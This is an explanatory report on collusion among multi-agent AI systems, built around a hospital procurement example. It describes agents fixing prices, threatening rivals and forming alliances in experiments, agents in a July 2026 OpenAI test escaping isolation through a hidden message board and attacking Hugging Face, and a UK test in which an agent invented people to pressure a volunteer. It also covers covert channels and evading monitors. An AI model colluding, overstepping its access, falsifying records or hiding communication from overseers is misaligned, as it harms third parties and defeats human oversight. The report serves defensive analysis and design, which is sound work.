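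Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication or an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which the parties only watch and match each other's moves. Halden Medical's sales agent would collude explicitly if it wrote to a rival, "Let's both stay at £46". It would collude tacitly if it listed gloves at £46, saw the rival do the same and left its price alone for as long as the rival did. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach tacit collusion.

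Both kinds of collusion are easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish a member who cheats. They are also easier when newcomers struggle to enter the market and outsiders monitor it poorly.

### Why a high price can last

Suppose three suppliers sell identical gloves that cost them £40 a carton, and the hospital buys 100 cartons a month from whichever is cheapest. If all three ask £46, the hospital picks one at random. The order earns a profit of £600 a month, so each supplier makes £200 a month on average. A supplier that asks £45.99 is certain to get the order and makes £599. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more.

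The choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of £1 of profit in the next round. With n equal sellers and a total profit of Π per round, a seller that keeps to the high price expects

(Π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(n(1 − δ))

while one that undercuts gets Π once. Keeping the price high is at least as good when Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share of the market to lose by breaking the agreement, but can still gain the whole market.

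If money loses 1% of its value to the suppliers each month, and the market has a 10% chance of ending each month, δ is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Colluding is then worth about £1,835 (£200/0.109) to each supplier, three times what undercutting brings. Even eight suppliers could keep the price up. The hospital would need ten suppliers, which gives a threshold of 0.9, before undercutting became more profitable than colluding.

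The condition shows only that a high price can last. Selling at cost in every round is just as stable, and the formula doesn't predict which of the two will happen. The condition also assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If the sellers knew, any of them could undercut the others in that round without being punished later. Expecting this, they would have no reason to keep prices high in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

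### Agents in simulated markets

Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in round 1 that a price war would only cut everyone's margins, and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

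Anthropic also counts the price matching as collusion, but it is weaker evidence than the agreed minimum prices. Competing sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices, since nobody buys from the more expensive one. Anthropic gives no figures for the matched prices.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a similar market with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. In each round, the sellers posted prices and could broadcast a short message. The cheapest seller won the sale, and tied sellers split the profit. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

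| Instructions to the sellers | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| The rules and the goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

With five runs per version, even the difference between 0 and 3 could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues call the behaviour tacit collusion, although the sellers could send messages. Their definition also includes any steady rise in prices, whether or not the sellers would have punished a seller for cheating.

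Another experiment tested whether agents would form alliances over a shared resource. Three agents, A, B and C, shared a processor with 20 cheap hours, and each had a two-stage, 10-hour job. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A did this after its first stage, always for C. In some trials it wrote that it was creating an ally, and in others that the move disrupted its competitors at no cost to itself. C often did the same for A. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, and B could not finish. A fee of $80 per move made the alliance temporary, and fewer runs ended in a monopoly.

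### High prices without a cartel

Under economists' definition, a cartel depends on how its members would respond if one of them cheated. Researchers can't determine this from prices alone, so Tran and Yu built a test to measure it. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and future random numbers, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round. Any later difference between the two markets, beyond small technical noise, comes from the cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers make one charge 1.63, a rival that drops to 1.63 in the next round has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.

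Even a seller that only maximises its current profit responds to a competitor's price cut. In this market, it lowers its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. The test therefore indicates a cartel only if the rival responds more strongly than that and cheating is unprofitable.

The table shows some of the results. A price index of 0 means the competitive price, and 1 means the price a monopolist would charge. Q-learners are simple programs that learn the value of each action by trial and error. Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 are language models.

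| Sellers | Price index | Rival's response | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheated | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Not clearly |

The two trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B charged nearly the same prices and earned the same profits when paired with copies of themselves. But the first version had learned only that its own price cuts led to lower prices, so it never cut prices and never punished a rival for doing so. The second had learned to match a rival's cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable, though only in four of nine training runs and mainly against large cuts. A new competitor could therefore undercut a pair of the first version without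 retaliation, but would face retaliation from a pair of the second.

Qwen3-8B set high prices because it favoured particular numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, as if changing the currency, the model's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, whereas real collusion would have left it unchanged. Of nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

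*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which pricing agents wrote about avoiding price wars and seemed to keep prices high partly because they feared retaliation. Tran and Yu, however, found that most agents that write about price wars never wage one. Both findings can be true, since an agent may fear a punishment that no rival would carry out.

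Only someone who can copy the agents can run the test. A marketplace that hosts its sellers' agents could do so. The hospital could test its own four agents, but not its suppliers' agents, because it can't copy them.

### Cartels in a vending-machine business

Training affects how readily agents collude. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business test from the company Andon Labs, AI agents run vending machines and compete for customers. According to Anderson, Claude models in this test often lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

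Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, but no longer showed their deception and power-seeking. In one run, it agreed on prices with its competitors and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they departed from the agreed price. When it declined to collude, the reason seemed to be the risk of a penalty in the simulation more than ethical objections. The model often identified its environment as a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers.

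Price-fixing was also common in a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Leaving out the training may also have made the model worse at business. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all other evaluations, which suggests that the loss was specific to business. But Andon Labs suspects that excessive reasoning also contributed. At its highest setting, the model wrote so much reasoning that its record needed compaction more than twice as often, and it did better at a lower setting. The two models also differ in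 many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training on either cartels or performance.

### How few bits a conspiracy needs

The hospital's message cap does little to prevent collusion. Agents need at most log₂k bits to agree on one of k options, because one agent can name its choice and the others can follow. Choosing among 16 prices takes 4 bits, and a 64-token message can carry up to 1,024 bits.

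Complicated plans also fit. Suppose the hospital's agents wanted to slip 20 of the month's 400 payments past the staff. There are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose the 20, so the list takes about 111 bits, or seven tokens in a perfectly efficient code.

Agents can coordinate without sending a message if one option is obvious to all of them. Three suppliers that take turns winning the hospital's orders need log₂3 ≈ 1.6 bits per order to name the next winner, but none if they go in alphabetical order. Agents running the same model are especially likely to find the same option obvious, as when 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch.

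Agents can also communicate through public information. A price between £40.00 and £49.99 can take 1,000 values, so it can carry almost 10 bits. Closing every direct link between selling agents still leaves them a channel if they can read each other's listings. Agents can also use something that nobody intended as a channel, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

A tight limit on communication is more useful when no option is obvious and conditions keep changing, because the agents then need a new agreement after each change. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which monitoring combined with message restrictions reduced coordination in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers. Because the two measures were combined, it is unclear how much the restrictions contributed.

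Closing a channel can also deprive auditors of evidence. In Anthropic's game, the agents with a private channel stated their plan in plain words, which an auditor could have read, while the agents without one left only a series of matching prices. However, agents whose logs look harmless may still be colluding, because language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

### Would very capable systems collude?

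Some safety proposals rely on AI systems to check other AI systems that are more capable than any person. These proposals fail if the checkers collude with the systems they check. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily avoid such collusion. He lists conditions that make it easier or harder, and the hospital's network has some of each.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | The hospital's agents |
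|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Only four exist |
| It works even when some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Splitting an invoice takes three agents, and any of them can refuse |
| The systems are alike | They differ in history, knowledge and goals | They may all run one model |
| They communicate freely | They have few, narrow channels | Six links with short messages |
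| They act repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each acts once and sees little | 400 payments a month |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge | Depends on their instructions |

Drexler adds that engineers have other reasons to create conditions that make collusion harder. For instance, competing proposals give better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that doesn't does not refute his claim.

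Critics reply that it is rash to assume twenty systems far more capable than people won't find a way to cooperate if they would all benefit. They may not need to exchange messages, because a system that can predict how the others reason could cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. Different goals wouldn't prevent this as long as each system preferred a share of control to none. The argument is strongest for copies of one model, since two copies in the same situation will probably make the same decision. Each can therefore reason that if it betrays the other, the other will betray it too.

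Drexler accepts that copies are a special case and would often treat them as a single source of information. He thinks limits can still work on them. A copy cannot act on what only another copy has learned unless that information reaches it, and copies without a shared clock cannot time a joint action.

Some evidence from today's agents suggests that thinking alike does not lead to cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Agreements between rivals can also be fragile. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke cooperative agreements with other agents while earning a record profit in Vending-Bench.

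Neither result is strong evidence about systems far more capable than these. The main disagreement is over whether such systems could overcome differences in knowledge and a lack of communication channels by reasoning alone, and no current experiment can settle that. A large, varied group might fail to collude even if two similar systems that communicate freely would succeed. Drexler's conditions are worth creating either way, but designers shouldn't treat them as a guarantee against collusion.

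### Countermeasures and their costs

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest measure, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents priced 22% above the benchmark with one model and 57% with another, while agents explicitly told not to collude priced 28 to 30% below it. However, Huang and colleagues found that warnings often failed when agents still gained from exploiting the rules. *Sticky Collusion* likewise cites a study in which a ban in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced rule worked. An instruction is worth including but isn't enough on its own.

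**Different model families.** Agents from different model families may be less likely to collude because they are less likely to make the same decisions. For example, the intake, coordinator and finance agents must all agree to split the £8,200 invoice. If each agrees half the time, the split succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5³) when they decide independently, but 50% of the time when they run the same model and always decide alike. However, there is little direct evidence that mixing families reduces collusion. Models from different companies have read much of the same text, so they may still share habits. Using models of different sizes doesn't seem to be enough to prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a larger model set a high price and a smaller one followed it. *Sticky Collusion* reports that language models of different sizes still colluded, but that collusion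 broke down when one of the sellers was a Q-learner. Mixed teams can also be less accurate, as Kim and colleagues found for centralised teams.

**Separate incentives.** Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which Q-learning sellers paid a penalty for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost vanished when it was large. The $80 fee in the queue experiment had a similar effect on alliances between language models. At the hospital, the finance agent's score could depend on how many of its payments later prove correct, so that it gains nothing from clearing invoices quickly. Separating incentives raises the risk of conflicts like the one between the stock agent, whose goal was plenty of gloves, and the finance agent, whose goal was low spending.

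Penalties are harder to apply to other people's agents. It may be impossible to establish which agent caused a joint outcome, and a developer can relaunch a banned agent with a trivial change. Competition authorities deal with a lack of evidence by rewarding the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, with smaller rewards for later reports. This would work only if rewards influence an agent's behaviour as strongly as fines influence a company's, and it might encourage false accusations.

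**Less public information.** Sellers can't punish a price cut they don't know about. That is why authorities often recommend sealed bids, and why the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to. If a cut stays secret for L rounds, the cheat collects the full profit L times, and the condition for a lasting high price becomes

δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n

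For the hospital's three suppliers, with δ = 0.891, a three-month delay is just too short to make secret undercutting more profitable than colluding. A supplier that undercut in secret would earn about £1,611, compared with £1,835 from colluding. With a four-month delay, it would earn £2,035 by undercutting, which is more than it would earn by colluding. A four-month delay could therefore give the hospital the same protection as finding seven more suppliers.

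The delay works only if the other suppliers can't tell that one of them is cheating. If nobody cheats, each supplier wins a third of the orders by chance and has a 20% chance of winning none in four months. A supplier that keeps to the high price and wins nothing in that time therefore can't be sure that anyone cheated. But if two suppliers tell each other that neither has won, which takes only one bit from each, they can be nearly certain that the third cheated, because this would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time. Secrecy also makes corruption easier to hide, and a public hospital may be legally required to publish its contracts. It could give auditors the bids immediately while delaying publication.

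**Audits of outcomes.** Authorities search bids for suspicious patterns, such as clustered prices or bidders taking turns to win. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which software trained on past cartel cases reliably separated collusive from competitive tenders, and some of these methods also worked in other countries. Such checks would cost the hospital little because it already has the bids. However, the software was trained on human cartels, and AI agents may collude differently. Tran and Yu's results are another reason to treat a suspicious price as grounds for an investigation, not as proof.

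The hospital can use their method on its own agents. It copies the network, makes the finance agent refuse one of the two £4,100 requests, and compares the other agents' behaviour with that in an unchanged copy. If the coordinator resubmits the same amount in smaller requests, the agents are working around the refusal. Developers should be careful about using these audit results in training. Anderson warns that penalising the unwanted behaviour a monitor detects may teach models to do it more subtly, as long as it still earns a high reward.

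### Removing the reward

Where the hospital controls the rules, it can remove the benefit of collusion instead of only detecting it. If the £5,000 limit applies to the total paid per invoice number, the agents gain nothing by splitting an invoice in two, however well they cooperate. They might then try to give each half its own invoice number, so the system should accept only numbers that staff or ordinary software have copied from the supplier's original document. Copying the numbers adds some work for each invoice, but the safeguard doesn't depend on the agents' motives or on anyone noticing a hidden agreement.

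The hospital can't remove the suppliers' reward in the same way, because a higher price will always bring them more profit. It can use sealed bids, late publication and an open invitation to new suppliers to make the reward harder to collect. Idowu and colleagues report that three companies in the French mobile phone market jointly avoided cheap contracts until a fourth entered in 2012, after which all three launched low-cost brands. But adding sellers doesn't always help. A study cited in *Sticky Collusion* found that collusion fell unevenly as their number grew. The hospital can also set a maximum price based on what gloves cost elsewhere. With a limit of £42, the most the three suppliers could gain together by colluding falls from £600 a month to £200. If the limit is below their real costs, however, nobody will sell the hospital gloves.

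## A case: the OpenAI agents of July 2026

Countermeasures to collusion are of little use if designers don't know that their agents can communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them ended up sharing an unapproved message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

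OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a technical report gives the details. Wijk and colleagues, from the AI evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

### From one note to a message board

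Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that stored software packages. They could also write to this service and see each other's activity on it, so it became an unintended channel for messages.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own.

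| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note |
| Late May | Agents get around the block on internet access, and an OpenAI team notices both this and the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package service fail |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, which clears the board |
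| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posts them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and stops the tests |

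Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, but according to OpenAI's technical report, staff had come across the board twice by then. The leaders who handled the failure in July didn't know about the board or didn't grasp what it meant, so they treated the problem as a break-in to one service. They removed a shared password and blocked the agents' route to administrator rights, but agents could still leave text where others would find it. The model behind most of the later activity had also trained while the first board existed, so anything it had learned from using the notes would have remained after they were erased.

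The tests that resumed on 7 July used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. The benchmark included 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, so agents invented the channel independently at least twice in one day.

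By 13 July, agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. In the attack, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

### How the group worked

The agents soon divided the work. Some looked for security weaknesses, some for credentials, and others kept track of who was doing what. Anything one agent discovered was immediately available to all. On 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others then dropped other projects to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, some perhaps only briefly.

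Nobody had designed a topology, and any agent could write to any other, but a few agents came to assign much of the work. One of them had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. This coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments at first and about 10% over its active periods. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 agents picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator.

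The group also invented rules for shared resources, such as naming an owner and asking others to hold off, but these worked unevenly. One agent found a shared file missing and its owner silent, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

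An automated analysis identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. Many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down, so it is unclear how much the loss of the coordinators contributed to the drop.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group by running experiments that could crash their sandbox or end their run, because the results might help others cheat. When one volunteer did not return from one of these experiments, the others posted warnings not to repeat it. A few agents looked for peers with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its own chances were already close to zero.

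That reasoning makes the sacrifices less surprising. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own result by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent proposed a kind of experiment but cancelled its own because the risk to its task was too high. Still, agents often shared useful discoveries with no benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any trying to take advantage of the others' work without contributing.

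### Doubts that didn't stop the attack

Agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The waiting agent treated this as authorisation, though the peer had no more authority than it did.

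A few agents refused to join, and objections sometimes worked. One agent wanted to ask the owner of a private dataset for access by email, but first asked the board for consent. A peer vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security, and the agent dropped it. Both agents applied an ethical rule to the email but ignored the more serious violation of using a computer that the group had broken into.

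None of the objections reached a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. They raised their concerns on the board instead, where the only authorities were other agents.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. They had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that the grader would also check how they found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. Later agents accepted this wrong idea from earlier ones. The agents could not easily correct it, because a run ended once its agent submitted an answer.

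It is also hard to tell how much more the agents achieved together than they would have alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent would probably have missed. They add that the group never found a general way to cheat the test, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. It was also unclear how much a shared forum helped in Anthropic's search for security flaws. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent can learn from another's discovery what to look for.

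### Why agents without links looked for each other

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. A model can start a few subagents, give them parts of its task and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training generalised, so that agents also sought out collaborators when they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone.

After the incident, the company searched its training records and found rare cases of this behaviour. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often only as a reminder to itself. Other agents found the note, inferred that they weren't alone and used the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

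The explanation is plausible, but the evidence also fits a broader one. The same model was learning that unapproved methods in general earn rewards. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but its tools didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Probing of this kind became more common during training. An agent that has learned to try every available tool may treat other agents as one more tool, even without training in teamwork. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to compare similar models trained with and without the collaboration tool.

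Wijk and colleagues mention one researcher's suggestion that training in collaboration might explain why agents took assignments from strangers. They did not investigate this because it was outside their agreed scope. Anderson would find this narrower explanation less worrying than a general strategy that models learn because it helps them earn rewards. If collaboration training is the main cause, developers can at least change it.

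### Did the group corrupt its members?

The group may have led its members to behave worse than they would have alone, or the board may have attracted agents that were already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson finds signs of harmful influence but points out that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they had already begun to explore how to cheat.

There is good evidence that some agents misbehaved without any encouragement. On 8 May, four days before the first note, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the package service to reach the internet. The 1,200 agents on the July board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started, 6% even if the total was only 20,000. Most of them had tasks that no model had solved, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

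This explains who reached the board better than it explains what happened next. Agents arrived hoping to pass a test, and most ended up attacking a company that had nothing to do with running it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons. Self-interest was therefore by far the most common motive. But the group supplied the target, the stolen credentials and the working methods, and gave at least some agents an excuse, so an agent could do more harm than it could have done alone without becoming more willing to cheat.

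A proper test would give equally stuck agents the same tasks with and without a board. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI has since blocked its own researchers from using too.

The test conditions are another reason for caution. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure what the models could do. It used none of the instructions that keep its commercial agents within bounds, and its monitors for agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. In a later experiment, adding the commercial instructions and harness reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face.

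Those are OpenAI's own figures, and it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors may do worse on something unfamiliar. A hundredfold reduction also helps less when agents work as a group than when they work separately, because once one agent had found the Hugging Face credentials, hundreds could use them.

The outside inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation is therefore the main source for the first board in May and for how agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the inquiry's report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

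The amount of data was also a problem, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified records of their own actions, though as far as the investigators could tell, they did so only in small trials. The main numbers are fairly reliable because the final set of transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board, but the accounts of what individual agents intended are less reliable.

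### Mythos 5 in a British test

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar case of agents making contact across separate tests, this time involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

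AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These 10 runs are not independent evidence, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. In the most serious part, the agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

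The conditions resembled OpenAI's in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity filters, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out to leave messages for each other. It is still unclear when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

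The case weakens any explanation that depends on something unique to OpenAI's training. It doesn't rule out teamwork training as the cause, because Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in similar ways. The activity was also much shorter at AISI, where monitoring picked up suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI, ten weeks passed between the first note and the end of the tests.

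### Which design steps would have mattered

The agents used the package service to leave each other messages and as their main route to the internet. Giving each run a separate, read-only copy would probably have prevented most of what followed. The agents found other places to leave messages, including outside websites, but they mostly needed the package service to reach them. OpenAI has since removed the service from its sandboxes.

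| What made the incident easier | What would have helped | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could write to a service that others could read | A read-only copy for each run | No free-text notes in shared records |
| Notes outlasted the run that wrote them | Erasing what a run has written when it ends | Clearing agents' temporary files every night |
| Some tasks were impossible | Credit for reporting a broken task | "Cannot match this order" counts as finished work |
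| Agents saw no way to reach a person | An alert that every agent can send | A queue that staff read each day |
| Agents took orders from strangers | Accepting instructions only over official links | The finance agent ignores requests it finds in records |

OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help, but it depends on the agents' judgement, which failed in July even in agents that had recognised the problem.

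The hospital has only four agents, but it handles 400 orders a month and starts each agent with a fresh record for every order, which makes 1,600 separate runs a month. If one run in 1,000 leaves a note where other agents can read it, the chance of at least one note in a month is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 80%. A note that stays in place can influence every later run. If the hospital erases these notes each night, each one can influence at most the rest of that day's 80 runs.

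The obvious place to leave a note is a supplier's record, which the intake agent can edit and the finance agent can read. A notes field of 500 characters holds about 4,000 bits, as much as four of the largest messages the hospital's links allow. The fields for 300 suppliers hold 1.2 million bits, as much as one link can carry in 29 days at its limit of 40 messages a day. The intake agent could fill them all in an afternoon, and none of it would appear in the logs of the official links. The hospital should replace the notes fields with fixed fields, such as delivery days chosen from a list.

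Some capacity will remain whatever the hospital does. The stock agent can put orders on hold, and if the finance agent can see the holds, the stock agent's choice of which of the day's 20 orders to hold could carry up to 20 bits. That is a tiny fraction of what the notes could carry, and staff already review every hold on the day it is made.

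## Testing, monitoring and stopping the whole network

The agents in the OpenAI and AISI incidents communicated through channels their designers had overlooked. The hospital's designers have probably overlooked something too, so they need to test the network as a whole, watch it while it runs and be able to stop it quickly.

### Six tests of the group

The hospital should test a copy of its network, with invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no real money. It should first run 300 past orders through the unchanged copy, then rerun them, changing one thing at a time.

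| Change | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything, with all the information | Wrong orders, broken rules, cost | The network breaks rules that the single agent keeps |
| Messages of 32 tokens, 128 tokens and any length | Wrong orders, confidential facts passed on | Errors fall sharply as messages get longer |
| Remove the stock agent | Orders placed without a stock count | Any such order |
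| Run the coordinator on a model from another family | Wrong orders, mistakes that agents share | Far fewer shared mistakes, which means the old agents were too alike |
| Make the stock agent report ten times the true shortage in 30 orders | False counts that lead to a payment, time until someone notices | The other agents pass the number on |
| Cut the link from the coordinator to the finance agent | Payments made | Any payment |

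Using the same orders each time makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a new model for the coordinator changes the results of 20 of the 300 orders. If 16 get worse and 4 get better, the change probably did harm, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.2% of the time. If 12 get worse and 8 get better, the figure is 50%, so the hospital would learn very little.

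The comparisons also help show whether a failure comes from the interaction between agents. Suppose the intake agent reveals confidential prices to suppliers in 12 of the 300 orders. The hospital cuts the link from the coordinator to the intake agent and runs the orders again. If the number stays at 12, the intake agent has the fault on its own. If it falls to 3, interaction made an existing fault worse, and if it falls to 0, the fault arises only when the agents work together. Yang and colleagues recommend such comparisons, but note that the method doesn't suit collusion, which cannot exist without a relation between the agents. They also warn that one change often alters several things. For example, removing the stock agent also removes its power to put orders on hold.

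Cutting a link can also reveal an unintended channel. With the link down, the hospital can put a random six-digit code in a supplier's email and give the finance agent a task that it cannot finish without the code. OpenAI's agents began looking for each other in this kind of situation. If the finance agent supplies the right code, the agents have almost certainly found another route, since a guess would be right one time in a million.

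### Teams that behave less ethically than one agent

Comparing a network with a single agent can uncover problems other than wrong orders. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, the experiment that Anderson cites, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 12 business tasks in which ethics conflicted with the business goal. In ten tasks, agents with different roles wrote a consulting proposal, such as one on how a regional bank could raise its profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, a team of agents wrote software, such as a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views.

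With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap in the automatic scores.

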